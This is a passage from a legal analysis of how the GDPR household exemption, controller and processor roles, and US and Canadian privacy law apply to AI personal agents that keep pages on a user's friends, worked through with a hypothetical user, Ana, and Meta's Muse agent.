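Contextual integrity can explain what is wrong with a page on Ben, but it doesn't give him anyone to complain to, as data protection law might. The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process personal data. A controller needs a legal ground for the processing, must tell people that it holds data about them, and must usually show them the data on request. Ana chose to connect her mailbox and chooses what to ask the agent, so she looks rather like a controller. If she had all of a controller's duties, she might have to write to Ben's mother about the reminder concerning her hip, but the household exemption usually spares her this.

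### What the regulation leaves out

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers all automated processing of personal data, and manual processing if the data belong in a filing system. An agent's memory is automated, so the regulation is relevant from the first entry. Article 2(2)(c) excludes processing "by a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company, "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". None of the regulation applies to an exempt user, not even the strict rules on health data in Article 9.

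The main guidance on what "purely personal" means is in Recital 18, one of the paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles and help lawyers interpret them. Under the recital, reproduced in gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, the activity must have "no connection to a professional or commercial activity". Examples "could include" correspondence, keeping addresses, and personal social networking or other personal online activity. Companies that provide the means for these activities remain subject to the regulation, so Ana's exemption does not extend to Meta.

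### Why the law stays out of private life

The earliest version of the household exemption identified in *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes* (Chen, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) is a Swedish amendment of 1982. It freed registers for personal use from the approval and reporting that Swedish law otherwise required. The reason given in the explanatory notes was that the state could not regulate every use of personal data in daily life, such as private notes, phone lists and letters.

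In 1990 the European Commission proposed a data protection directive that would exempt files an individual held "solely for private and personal purposes". The Commission thought such files, for example a personal electronic diary, were unlikely to invade anyone's privacy. A draft recital gave another reason, that a personal address file falls within its owner's right to privacy. The Council dropped that recital, but the 1995 directive still listed records of addresses, along with correspondence, as examples of the "purely personal or household activity" it exempted. In 2016 the GDPR kept that phrase and added the online examples and the condition about professional or commercial activity. Chen, Edwards and colleagues doubt that this widened the exemption, because the directive introduced its examples with "such as", while the GDPR uses only the weaker "could include".

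The history of the household exemption suggests three reasons for it. Applying data protection law at home would be unfair because the duties are out of proportion to what people do there, unnecessary because the risk to others is small, and invasive because people would have to disclose private papers. If Ana had to answer Ben's request for his data, he could read what she wrote about him during their quarrel over money. A woman keeping notes on a violent husband would be in a far worse position, since he could ask to see them.

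The belief that private files carry little risk is harder to defend now, because an AI agent's files hold far more than their owner typed. The worry about having to disclose private notes is as strong as ever. An agent might help a user draft the notices that a data controller has to send, but the user's notes would be just as private.

### Four cases at the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) defined the limits of the household exemption in four cases under the 1995 directive. These rulings still matter because the GDPR repeats the directive's key wording.

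In 1998, Bodil Lindqvist, who taught religion in the Swedish parish of Alseda, made web pages at home for people preparing for confirmation. She described herself and 18 parish colleagues in a mildly humorous way, gave some of their phone numbers and family circumstances, and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time. She removed the pages when she learned that some colleagues disliked them, but a Swedish court still fined her 4,000 kronor (about €450). In *Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU held that the household exemption covers only activities in the course of private or family life, which clearly does not include publishing data online to "an indefinite number of people". It also classed the foot injury as health data, so the operation on Ben's mother would count too.

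In October 2007 František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his family's house because unknown attackers had troubled them for years and had broken their windows several times. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, and recorded over old footage when the disk was full. Only he had access to the footage, and he published none of it. Within days somebody broke a window with a catapult, and the footage helped to identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was lawful, and the Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had committed several offences, including filming people in the street without their consent.

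In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), the CJEU denied Ryneš the household exemption. The court reasoned that exceptions to a fundamental right must be narrow and that the directive exempted only "purely" personal activities. A camera that covers even part of a public space is "directed outwards from the private setting" of its owner. The ruling did not make the camera illegal, because the directive allowed controllers to rely on legitimate interests, such as protecting a family. The court also said that letters and address books are purely personal even if they "incidentally concern" the private life of others, which is the most useful passage for Ana.

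The notes in the CJEU's *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018) are the closest match to an agent's memory. Jehovah's Witnesses going door to door in Finland wrote down people's names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances as a memory aid for the next visit, without those people's knowledge. The community maintained that these were informal personal notes that it never saw.

The judges refused the exemption for two reasons. Preaching is by nature directed outwards, because its purpose is to reach people outside the faith. The preachers also passed some of the data to their congregations, which kept lists of people who wanted no more visits, and this made the data available to a potentially unlimited number of readers. Freedom of religion protected the preaching but did not make it a private activity.

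The Finnish court that referred the case had stressed that the notes were about strangers and their religion, which made them more than an address book. The CJEU based its decision on neither fact. It repeated that "personal" describes the activity of whoever processes the data, not the person the data is about. The exemption can therefore cover sensitive notes about a stranger, and may not cover notes about a close friend if their author uses them for something public.

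Sergejs Buivids filmed police officers in a Latvian station while he was giving a statement, and put the video on YouTube without restricting who could watch it. In *Buivids* (2019), the CJEU held that the household exemption did not apply because he had published the video without restricting access. The court added that a single recording counts as processing and that the officers' public role made no difference. It left the Latvian court to decide whether he had acted solely for journalistic purposes, in which case separate exceptions might protect him.

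According to Chen, Edwards and colleagues, as of 2020 the EU Court of Justice had never upheld anyone's claim to the exemption. The exemption may still cover many everyday activities, because people seldom go to court over something like an address book, and the disputes that reach the Court are likely to be the doubtful ones.

### A working test

The cases and the recital together suggest four questions about any use of an agent:

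- Purpose: is the user acting for her own private or family life?
- Audience: can an open-ended number of people get at the data?
- Reach: does the activity extend into public space, or otherwise outwards from her private setting?
- Work: does it have any connection with a profession or a business?

The household exemption requires a private purpose, but that alone is not enough. Ryneš wanted only to protect his family, had no audience and was not doing business, yet the exemption did not cover him because his camera filmed the public footpath.

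Shorter versions of the test can mislead. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption* describes the exemption as covering data that an individual keeps for personal, family, household or recreational purposes, provided they do not use it for work or make it public. Taken literally, that would have exempted Ryneš's camera.

A recent English case suggests that a dispute among acquaintances can raise the question of whether the exemption applies, just as a camera or a preacher's notebook can. The United Kingdom kept the exemption in its own version of the GDPR, and on 17 July 2026 Mrs Justice Hill ruled on a dispute at the Greenwich Yacht Club. According to *The extent of the purely personal and household carve-out*, a former commodore sued another member over messages in a club WhatsApp group, posts on Facebook and a website called "barge-gate", all arising from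 mooring payments for a Dutch barge. *Data law not always plain sailing* (2026), a bulletin from the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, uses the judgment to illustrate both the reach and the limits of the exemption.

### Applying the test to Ana

The table gives the likely answer for Ana herself. Her provider's position is separate.

| What Ana does with the agent | Exempt? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
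| Keeps private reminders about Ben | Yes | Largely settled |
| Keeps a page of inferences about him | Probably | Argued |
| Keeps notes on sales contacts | No | Settled |
| Wears a recorder in public | Probably not | Argued |
| Sends Ben's address to a mutual friend | Probably | Little argued |
| Lets any agent that asks have his details | No | Follows closely from *Lindqvist* |
| Researches Ben's new partner | Probably, if the search is modest | Argued |

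The reminder about the operation comes from a friend's message, only Ana sees it, and its purpose is solely to help her be a good friend. That is very close to the recital's example of correspondence. A page on Ben is a less certain case, because one could argue that a page under his name concerns him on purpose, whereas a letter concerns other people incidentally. But address books are also organised by name, and the CJEU accepted them.

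A better argument against Ana is that her agent sends the data to a company's computers. Chen, Edwards and colleagues think that spreading personal data beyond the domestic sphere is enough to lose the exemption. But if that were always true, nobody's webmail would be exempt. The recital's statement that companies supplying the means for exempt activities remain subject to the regulation would also have little purpose, since using such a company would itself end the exemption.

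If Ana sells insurance and the agent keeps similar pages on her customers, those pages have an obvious link to her work and are not exempt, although her employer may be the controller if she keeps them on its behalf. If Ben asks her for a quote and the agent consults his page, with its note about his bad winter, it is using what he confided as a friend for a commercial purpose, and that use is no longer purely personal. Whether the rest of his page also loses the exemption is open, though the Court's focus on the activity rather than the file suggests that it does not.

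A recorder that Ana wears to a restaurant picks up the couple at the next table. *Ryneš* counts against her, because covering even part of a public space was enough to lose the exemption in that case. She could reply that Ryneš's camera ran for six months from a fixed position, while she recorded one dinner. That reply is weaker after *Buivids*, where the court treated a single recording as processing. But Buivids had published his video, so the court did not have to decide about a recording that its maker keeps to himself. If taken literally, *Ryneš* would also deny the exemption to a father who films his children on a crowded beach, which few people would want. If Ana hosts the dinner at home, the public-space argument no longer applies, but as Chen, Edwards and colleagues point out, the court has not said whether a camera pointed entirely inside a family home is exempt.

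SCL's *Buivids*, a commentary critical of both camera cases, argues that in *Ryneš* the Court confused the subject of the processing with its purpose. On this view, Ryneš should have kept the exemption because he was protecting his home, regardless of what the camera recorded. A purpose test would help Ana at the restaurant and the father on the beach. But a man who films his former wife's street out of jealousy also has a purely private purpose, so purpose cannot be the only test.

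When an agent passes information on, the exemption depends mostly on whether the audience is limited. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention of 2018, which Chen, Edwards and colleagues quote, treats sharing within a family or "a restricted circle of friends" as private. The convention is not EU law, but its exemption has almost the same wording as the EU's. If Ana's agent sends Ben's address to a mutual friend's agent so that the friend can post a birthday card, the exchange is much like sending the address in a letter. An agent that gives the address to any other agent with a plausible request is not sharing within a restricted circle. The Finnish case about the congregations' lists suggests that a court would consider who could obtain the data as well as who did.

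Agents can also disclose personal data without their users' knowledge, a problem that none of the four cases raised. Lindqvist, Ryneš, the preachers and Buivids all knew what they were recording or publishing, but Matt Robb did not know that Muse was giving his address to the buyer of his keyboard. If Ana's agent did the same with Ben's address, a court would have to decide whether an act Ana neither ordered nor noticed was still part of her personal activity. It might also have to decide whether selling one old keyboard is commercial.

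Ana's request to find out everything about Ben's new partner has a private purpose, an audience of one and no connection to her job. The partner is a stranger to her, but the reasoning in the Jehovah's Witnesses case makes that less important. The recital includes personal online activity, and looking up a dinner guest surely qualifies. The exemption is less certain for an agent that gathers a stranger's race results, workplace and usual cafés, and then keeps watching for more, because it is directed at people outside the home, as Ryneš's camera was. None of the four judgments settles whether the open web is a "public space" in this sense. If Ana wanted the same information about someone applying to rent her flat, the link to a business would probably take her request outside the exemption.

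### Whether users should answer as controllers

Some of these doubts arise from two assumptions that Chen, Edwards and colleagues identify behind the rule. The first is that domestic activities stay within visible boundaries, like an address book in a drawer. The second is that the law can assign all responsibility to one party and none to another. Connected devices undermine both assumptions because they send data to distant servers, may detect visitors' and neighbours' devices, and involve several companies as well as the householder.

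There is some support for narrowing the household exemption for powerful technology. Ben's dentist has a controller's duties for a file on Ben's teeth, while Ana has none for her page on his health, money and character. That difference is hard to justify by the harm each file could do. The Court's insistence on a high level of protection also supports a narrower exemption. Narrowing it would also give Ben a right to see the page, instead of leaving him to depend on Ana's goodwill.

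But Chen, Edwards and colleagues worry mainly about the opposite danger, that liability might lead people to avoid tools that protect everyone in the house. They studied two research projects meant to make homes safer. Databox keeps household data on a local device so that it can be analysed there and not on a company's servers, and Defence Against Dark Artefacts looks for signs that someone has hijacked a device on the home network. Both may handle data about visitors. On the Court's narrow reading, a householder who installs either one risks losing the exemption and becoming a controller, possibly jointly with its developers. The deterrent effect is a prediction, and the article gives no evidence of how many people would be put off.

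The same difficulty would arise with an agent that ran entirely on Ana's own computer. This would be better for Ben, because no outside company would receive his emails. But the developer might have no ongoing role in the processing, so Ana could be the only one with a controller's duties. A law that narrowed the exemption because agents are powerful could therefore give her a reason to choose the cloud version.

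It is also doubtful that Ana could perform a controller's duties, which include telling people what their data will be used for. *Applicability of the GDPR on Personal Household Robots* (Gültekin Várkonyi, 2021) describes household robots that would constantly profile the people around them and produce outputs that are almost impossible to foresee. Each conclusion about a person becomes new personal data. Similarly, Ana could tell Ben that her agent reads his emails, but not what it will conclude from them next month.

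Users who are exempt from data protection law are still subject to other laws. The yacht club claimant also sued for harassment, breach of confidence and misuse of private information, and Chen, Edwards and colleagues note that separate rules protect the confidentiality of communications. These remedies vary between countries, and most are of little use to someone who does not know the page exists. Still, they target people who do something harmful with information, without requiring every user of an agent to take on the compliance duties of an organisation.

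Chen, Edwards and colleagues would prefer to match duties to the kind of control each party has. In their scheme, which they call a preliminary sketch, the system's developers control its structure, device makers control what it collects, app developers control how it interprets the data, and the householder controls which functions are switched on. The householder would be responsible for abusing those functions, for instance by monitoring the neighbours' digital activity, but not for everything the system does. Ana would therefore be responsible for ordering a dossier on Ben's partner, but not for a conclusion about Ben that the agent drew without being asked.

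That seems a fairer division than either extreme, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts an activity either completely or not at all. The Court allows controllers who share responsibility to bear different degrees of it, but only when the exemption doesn't cover them. A judge would have to find that acting on her curiosity about a friend's girlfriend was not a purely personal activity before holding Ana accountable for the dossier under the GDPR.

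## What the provider owes people who never signed up

The household exemption covers Ana but not the company behind her agent. The last sentence of Recital 18 keeps such companies under the GDPR as "controllers or processors". The distinction matters greatly to Ben because a controller must answer to him for holding his data, whereas a processor answers mainly to its customer, in this case Ana.

### Controller, processor or both

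A processor handles personal data on someone else's behalf, as a payroll bureau does for an employer. It has to keep the data secure and follow its customer's instructions, but an employee who wants to see his file asks the employer. If two parties decide together why and how to process the data, they are joint controllers, and the employee can approach either of them. These roles depend on who makes the decisions in practice. *Between a rock and a hard place* (De Conca, 2020), a study of smart speakers, cites advice from European regulators that naming a party as controller has no effect if that party can't actually make the decisions. A company can be a processor for one operation and a controller for another.

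Suppose Ana dictates a note about the operation and Meta only stores it. She has decided what to record and why, so Meta looks like a processor. But Ana is exempt, so nobody has a controller's duties, and Ben's mother can't demand a copy from anyone. Since the recital mentions processors, the legislators seem to have accepted this result. It does little harm for something like an online address book.

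The pages that Muse keeps are different because Ana never asked for them. Meta instructs Muse to keep a page on each person she knows, and decides what headings the page has and how often Muse updates it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, treats whose data to process, which data to process and for how long as decisions for a controller. Meta could reply that Ana adopted its choices when she signed up, much as a small firm adopts the standard settings of its accounting software. That reply would be stronger if it were clear that most users knew about the pages.

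Meta's position is weakest when it learns from the data, because improving Muse is the company's own purpose. Van Mil and Quintais (2022), in *A Matter of (Joint) control*, recall a similar case with voice assistants, in which Amazon, Apple and Google reportedly had contractors listen to recordings for quality control without users' knowledge. Users had not asked for this review. Meta says it removes identifying details from what Muse learns, and truly anonymous lessons would fall outside the GDPR. But removing the details is itself processing, so Meta needs a legal ground for that step.

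The nearest precedent concerns WhatsApp, another Meta company, whose users can upload their phone's address book, including the numbers of people who do not use WhatsApp. The company argued that it handled those numbers as a processor for its users. In 2021 the Irish Data Protection Commission found that it was a controller and that it had failed to give non-users the information the GDPR requires. The Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million for this and other transparency failures, and WhatsApp challenged the outcome in court. By the same reasoning, a company is probably also the controller of a page its own software writes about a stranger's character.

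### Whether the user shares the responsibility

Ana might be a joint controller with Meta if the exemption did not protect her. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the CJEU held that the administrator of a Facebook page was a joint controller of its visitors' data. As De Conca explains, the administrator could not negotiate Facebook's terms and received only anonymous statistics. But it had chosen criteria for its audience, and by creating the page it had caused Facebook to place cookies on visitors' computers. A year later, in *Fashion ID*, the court held that a shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its website shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did next.

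On that reasoning, connecting a mailbox looks like enough to make the user a joint controller. Van Mil and Quintais reach much the same conclusion about Google Assistant. They think its users will probably be joint controllers with Google, and sometimes with outside developers, at least when the assistant collects other people's data and perhaps when it passes it on. They see this as a sign that the rules overreach.

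De Conca accepts that the definition could cover the owner of a smart speaker but argues that courts should exempt owners, with certain exceptions. Her main reason is the imbalance of power between owners and providers. An owner can mute the microphone and delete the logs. On Google's speaker, the owner can also open and erase a separate log of voices that the speaker cannot match to a profile. But the owner can't change what Google or Amazon does with the recordings before the owner deletes them.

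There is also a practical objection. According to Chen, Edwards and colleagues, regulators had pictured joint controllers as companies that divide their duties by agreement, but the court later found joint control wherever a technical arrangement ties two parties together. Ana and Meta have no such agreement, and the GDPR can hold each joint controller liable for all of the damage. If Meta's software mishandled Ben's page, he could claim everything from Ana and leave her to recover Meta's share.

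The court widened joint control so that anyone harmed by processing would have someone to hold responsible. If Meta is a controller in its own right, Ben can hold it responsible without Ana being a controller too. The better reading therefore seems to be that Ana is exempt and Meta is the controller of the pages and of what it learns from them, though no court has yet ruled on an assistant agent of this kind.

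### Russmedia and data that users supply

On 2 December 2025, in *Russmedia* (C-492/23), the CJEU rejected a defence similar to Meta's argument that its users choose what to share. An unknown person had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, saying that a woman offered sexual services and including her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

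The court held that the marketplace was a controller of the woman's data even though a user had written the advertisement. The marketplace's terms let it copy, change and pass on what users posted, so it was publishing for its own commercial purposes. It also determined how advertisements appeared. The court said a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse to publish unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The rules that shield hosting companies from liability for users' content did not release the marketplace from these duties.

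*Russmedia* makes it harder for a provider to argue that it is not responsible for Ben's data because Ana supplied them. The duty to check in advance is harder to apply to a personal assistant. The advertisement was open to anyone on the internet, and much of the court's concern was that the woman could not get it back, whereas only Ana and her agent normally see Ben's page. Checking every incoming email for sensitive facts about other people would also mean reading the mailbox more closely, which could reduce the privacy of the people who wrote to it. The case is a much closer comparison if the agent publishes something, such as a Marketplace listing that names Ben.

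### A legal ground for the page

A controller needs one of the six grounds in Article 6. Ben has not consented, and the ground for performing a contract applies only if he is a party to it. The grounds for legal duties, emergencies and public tasks rarely apply to data about a friend. That leaves legitimate interests. To rely on this ground, the controller must identify a lawful interest of its own or of a third party, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that Ben's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

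Ana counts as a third party for this purpose, so her wish to be a good friend is a relevant interest. Keeping Ben's address and the fact that he is vegetarian would pass easily, because she needs both, he told her both, and he would be surprised if she had to ask again.

The line about Ben going quiet under strain is harder to justify. Ana can look after her friend without a written judgement of his character, so the provider would struggle to show that she needs one. The same applies to notes on tensions between Ben and a mutual friend, which may have nothing to do with her. In the provider's favour, a page that only Ana can open and no advertiser receives intrudes less than one that is shared.

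Using Ben's data to improve the product is hardest to justify, because it mainly benefits the company and Ben gets nothing from it. Under the GDPR's recitals, weighing the company's interests against Ben's should take into account what he can reasonably expect from his relationship with the controller, and he has no relationship with Meta.

### Health data and what they reveal

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation, unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not among them. The exceptions most likely to matter here apply when the person concerned has explicitly consented or has manifestly made the information public herself. Ben's mother has done neither. If the provider is the controller of the reminder about her hip, that reminder is the hardest of Ana's three requests to make lawful, even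 though it is the most considerate.

Leaving out openly medical details would not solve the problem, because the CJEU also counts data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. *OT* (C-184/20), decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required certain officials' declarations of interests, which named their spouses or partners, to be published online. The court held that publishing a partner's name can disclose a person's sexual orientation, so the strict rules apply to the name. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the court added that the rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it.

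Ben's Thursdays at the clinic would therefore probably count as health data once an agent infers a condition from them, even though one in four such inferences was wrong in the earlier calculation. Read literally, these rulings cover almost any mailbox, since a few years of anyone's email will reveal somebody's illness, faith or love life. That reading would also make ordinary webmail unlawful, and nobody seems to believe it is.

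There are two ways to avoid that result. One is to treat the provider as only a processor for whatever the user deliberately stores, which would exempt the reminder but not an unrequested guess about Ben's health. The other comes from *GC and Others* (2019), where the court held that a search engine must apply the rules on sensitive data within its powers and capabilities, which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. *Russmedia* was stricter and required checks in advance. An agent that only retrieves Ana's emails resembles a search engine, but one that writes its own conclusions about Ben has less claim to such leniency, because it needs no removal request to identify what it has written.

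### Telling Ben

When a controller obtains data about a person from someone else, Article 14 requires it to inform the person the data describes. The notice must identify the controller and state what kinds of data it holds, where the data came from, and why and on what legal ground it holds it. The notice is due within a month at the latest, or with the first message if the controller uses the data to contact that person.

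Meta could hardly claim that it cannot reach Ben, since his email address is in Ana's mailbox. But Article 14 also makes an exception when informing people would take disproportionate effort, and the recitals list the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as relevant factors. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so the stronger argument against notices is that they would do harm. Each would reveal that one of Ben's friends uses an agent and, if it named the source, which friend. If half of his 150 contacts had agents, he would receive 75 notices and probably stop reading them. A notice to a violent husband could endanger the woman keeping notes on him.

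A controller that relies on the exception still has to protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. It might post a prominent notice explaining what Muse records about non-users and how they can object. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of 75 emails, but Ben would learn only that Muse might have a page about him, and he would have to go looking for the notice. Messages that the agent itself writes to Ben are a better place to inform him, because it is already contacting him. A line at the bottom could identify what wrote the message and where he can ask about his data.

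### When Ben asks to see his page

Suppose Ben reads about Muse and writes to Meta. Under Article 15, he can ask whether Meta holds data about him and obtain a copy, along with any available information about where it came from. This right covers opinions as well as facts. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, and a judgement of Ben's character is at least as much about him as those comments were about the candidate.

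To answer Ben, Meta would have to search its users' private records. It does not know which users are his friends, so it would have to search all users' records. A search by email address would find some of the pages about him, but not those that Muse has pieced together from other people's remarks. A search by name would find too many pages. If Muse keeps 200 million pages, 50 for each weekly user, and one person in 100,000 shares Ben's full name, about 2,000 pages would have that name as their heading. A person or a program would then have to read them to work out which are about him, and most of the people described would be strangers who had made no request.

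Suppose the search correctly finds Ana's page. It contains both Ben's data and Ana's: their quarrel over money, what she thinks he needs, and the advice her agent gave her. Under Article 15, the copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, so Meta could remove some lines. But even with Ana's name removed, Ben could still tell from the page who wrote to whom about a walking holiday in Wales. The request might also come from someone pretending to be Ben to learn what all his friends know.

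The encryption that Meta has promised would settle the matter in Ana's favour, because Meta could no longer search the page. Under Article 11, a controller doesn't have to fulfil most of these requests if it can show that it can't identify the person in its data, unless the person supplies information that lets it do so. Ben could supply his address, but Meta would have nothing readable to compare it with. Encryption would be Ben's best protection from Meta, but it would also prevent him from finding out what Meta's software has written about him.

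Objection and erasure require less disclosure. Under Article 21, Ben can object to processing based on legitimate interests, for reasons relating to his own situation. Meta must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override his. If it has none, Article 17 requires it to erase the data. Meta could pass the objection to every agent. Each agent would check its own user's files and delete any page on Ben, without telling him or Meta whether it had found one. This might work even if the files are encrypted, since the agent can still read them.

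The agent would need to keep Ben's address on a list of people it must not profile, or it could write the page again from the same emails. That list would still hold some data about him. Ana also has rights over her own correspondence. Ben's objection could reasonably be grounds for deleting the inferences about him, but it should not be grounds for deleting his letters from her mailbox or stopping her from setting a reminder to call him.

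If Meta refused, Ben could complain to the data protection authority in Berlin, where he lives. The Irish authority normally leads investigations into Meta's European services. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ben could also sue for compensation, but he would have to prove some damage, which is difficult when he has never seen the page.

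### If Ana lived in Toronto

If Ben stayed in Berlin and Ana used Muse in Toronto, the GDPR could apply to his data in two ways under Article 3, whatever his nationality. It covers processing in the context of the activities of a company's EU establishment, wherever the processing happens. It also covers companies without an EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

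For the first route to apply, the work of Meta's large Dublin subsidiary would have to be connected with Ana's Canadian account. In *Google Spain* (2014), the CJEU found such a connection because Google's Spanish office sold the advertisements that paid for the search engine. Muse carries no advertising, according to Axios, although Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Without advertising sold from Dublin, the first route is uncertain for a user in Toronto.

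Monitoring is a more promising ground, because Meta offers Ben nothing through Ana's account, but her agent may update a page every hour on where he goes, how he feels and whom he has fallen out with, all in Berlin. In its guidance on territorial scope, the EDPB says that not all online collection counts as monitoring, and it looks at whether the collector intends to use the data about someone's behaviour later. Muse keeps its pages for later use. A single note that Ben is vegetarian would not be enough, though, and Meta could argue that Ana is the one taking an interest in him.

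European regulators have applied the monitoring rule to Clearview AI, an American company with no European customers. It collected photographs from the web for a face-recognition service. The French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview denied that the GDPR applied to it, and collecting fines from a firm with no office in Europe is difficult. Meta has offices and assets in Europe, so the rule would be easier to enforce against it, if the rule applied.

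In that case Ben's rights could have begun in September, when the first North American user with a friend in Berlin connected a mailbox, regardless of when Muse opened in the EU. The answer would be simpler if Ana lived in Berlin and Ben in Toronto, because her account would belong to Meta's European business and the GDPR would protect him too.

### The Digital Omnibus and the regulators

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. They are not yet law. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplifying the rules. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has a position too, which Rudl expects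 in February.

The Commission wanted data without direct identifiers to fall outside the GDPR when the company holding it could not reasonably identify the people concerned. A provider might then have argued that lessons drawn from Ben's page, with his name removed, were no longer personal data for that provider. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the change would fragment the law "at the very first step". White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes or similar markers.

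The Commission also proposed a provision on legitimate interests as a ground for developing and operating AI. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of briefing slides, records that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the provision. According to Rudl, the member states' position allows AI training on that ground, with a right to object. This might make it easier for Meta to train models on Ana's conversations about Ben, though Meta would still have to weigh Ben's interests.

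The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, lists an unconditional right to object among the safeguards that could count in a company's favour. That would be better for Ben than Article 21, which requires him to give reasons. The draft would also permit sensitive data that remain in an AI system by accident despite efforts to keep them out. This exception excludes data that the system acquires directly or receives while in use, so it would not cover an agent that reads about his mother's hip through a connector. The wording may have changed by October.

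Two other changes in the June draft matter less for Ben. One relaxes the Article 13 duty to inform people about data collected directly from them, for simple relationships such as a craftsman's with his clients, but Ben depends on Article 14. The other lets controllers refuse an access request if they can demonstrate an abusive intention, for example because the person offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit, but Ben only wants to see his page. A third change could help him because it would extend the duty of data protection by design and by default to processors. A provider that persuaded a court it was merely Ana's processor would then still have some responsibility for how it designed its product.

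Parliament may be more protective. In June a joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

There is still little guidance on agents. The closest EU-wide document seems to be the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, which recognise "accidental users", people whose speech a device picks up although they didn't intend to use it. Ben falls outside even that category, because his information arrives through someone else's mailbox. A January 2026 report on agentic AI from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office stresses that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or deploy. Neither document settles who is responsible for a page about a user's friend.

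### The United States and Canada

The United States has no general federal data protection law, so Ben's protection there would depend on how the agent obtained his words and which state's law applied. Federal law allows a person to record a conversation if one participant consents, so Ana's own consent is enough when she takes part. California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Ana might break the law herself if she wore a recorder to dinner with Ben in Los Angeles. But European law would probably exempt her if she was hosting the dinner at home.

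Recording laws have given non-users a way to sue the makers of note-takers. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no account with the transcription company Otter.ai, brought a class action in California. He alleged that, without his consent, Otter's software recorded a Zoom meeting he was in and the company used the recording to train its models. A separate case in Illinois accuses Fireflies.AI of collecting a meeting participant's voiceprint in breach of the state's biometric data law. The allegations in both cases are unproven, but the plaintiffs are in Ben's position.

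California courts have also had to decide whether a provider is a tool or an eavesdropper, a question close to the European one about processors and controllers. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called businesses complained that Google's AI had listened in on the businesses' behalf. Google replied that it was only the businesses' tool. The judge let the case proceed because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it had done so. Under that test, whether a provider's terms allow it to learn from a conversation could matter more than what it actually learns.

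Email is harder to fit into these laws, because they mostly concern interception, and Ben's message has already reached Ana when her agent reads it. A partial precedent is a 2013 case in which people who did not use Gmail sued Google for scanning messages they had sent to Gmail users. The judge refused to accept at that early stage that they had consented simply by writing to a Gmail address. A year later she declined to let the case continue as a class action, partly because senders might have known different things about the scanning. Agents would raise the same difficulty, since some of Ben's friends have read about Muse and others have not.

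State privacy acts give residents rights against companies even when nothing was recorded. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and the state's attorney general has advised that people can ask to see them. However, its right to deletion covers only information a business collected from the person making the request. Ben's page comes from Ana's mailbox, so he might be able to read it but not have it erased. Virginia's right to deletion also covers data about a person obtained from other sources.

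*Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), questions whether Muse is mainly a new way for Meta to collect personal data. It also warns that the word "agent" can suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, which today's products do not have. If Meta's agent has no such duty to Ana, who uses it, it has none to Ben, who never signed up. No regulator in North America or Europe seems to have announced a formal investigation into the pages that Muse keeps on non-users.

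Canada's federal privacy act, like the GDPR, exempts individuals who handle information for personal or domestic purposes and applies to companies in their commercial activities. It relies more heavily on consent than the GDPR does and has no equally broad legitimate-interests ground. The federal Privacy Commissioner took Facebook to court over the personality quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica affair. In 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal held that Facebook had failed to obtain meaningful consent from the installers' friends, who never had the chance to read the app's terms. Facebook sought leave to appeal to the Supreme Court. The case involved data passed to an outside app, and Muse is Meta's own product, but a Muse user's friends have not had a chance to read its terms either.

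## How well agents protect third parties, and which safeguards help

Most of Ben's legal rights help him only after an agent has handled his information, and only if he hears about it. Until then, he depends on how the agent behaves. To protect him, the agent has to notice that a piece of information concerns someone other than Ana, judge whether a given use of it is appropriate, and act on that judgment while carrying out her request. An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others. When asked, it might correctly answer that Ana's colleague should not be told about the operation on Ben's mother, and still mention the operation in the weekly summary it sends that colleague.

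### Noticing and judging

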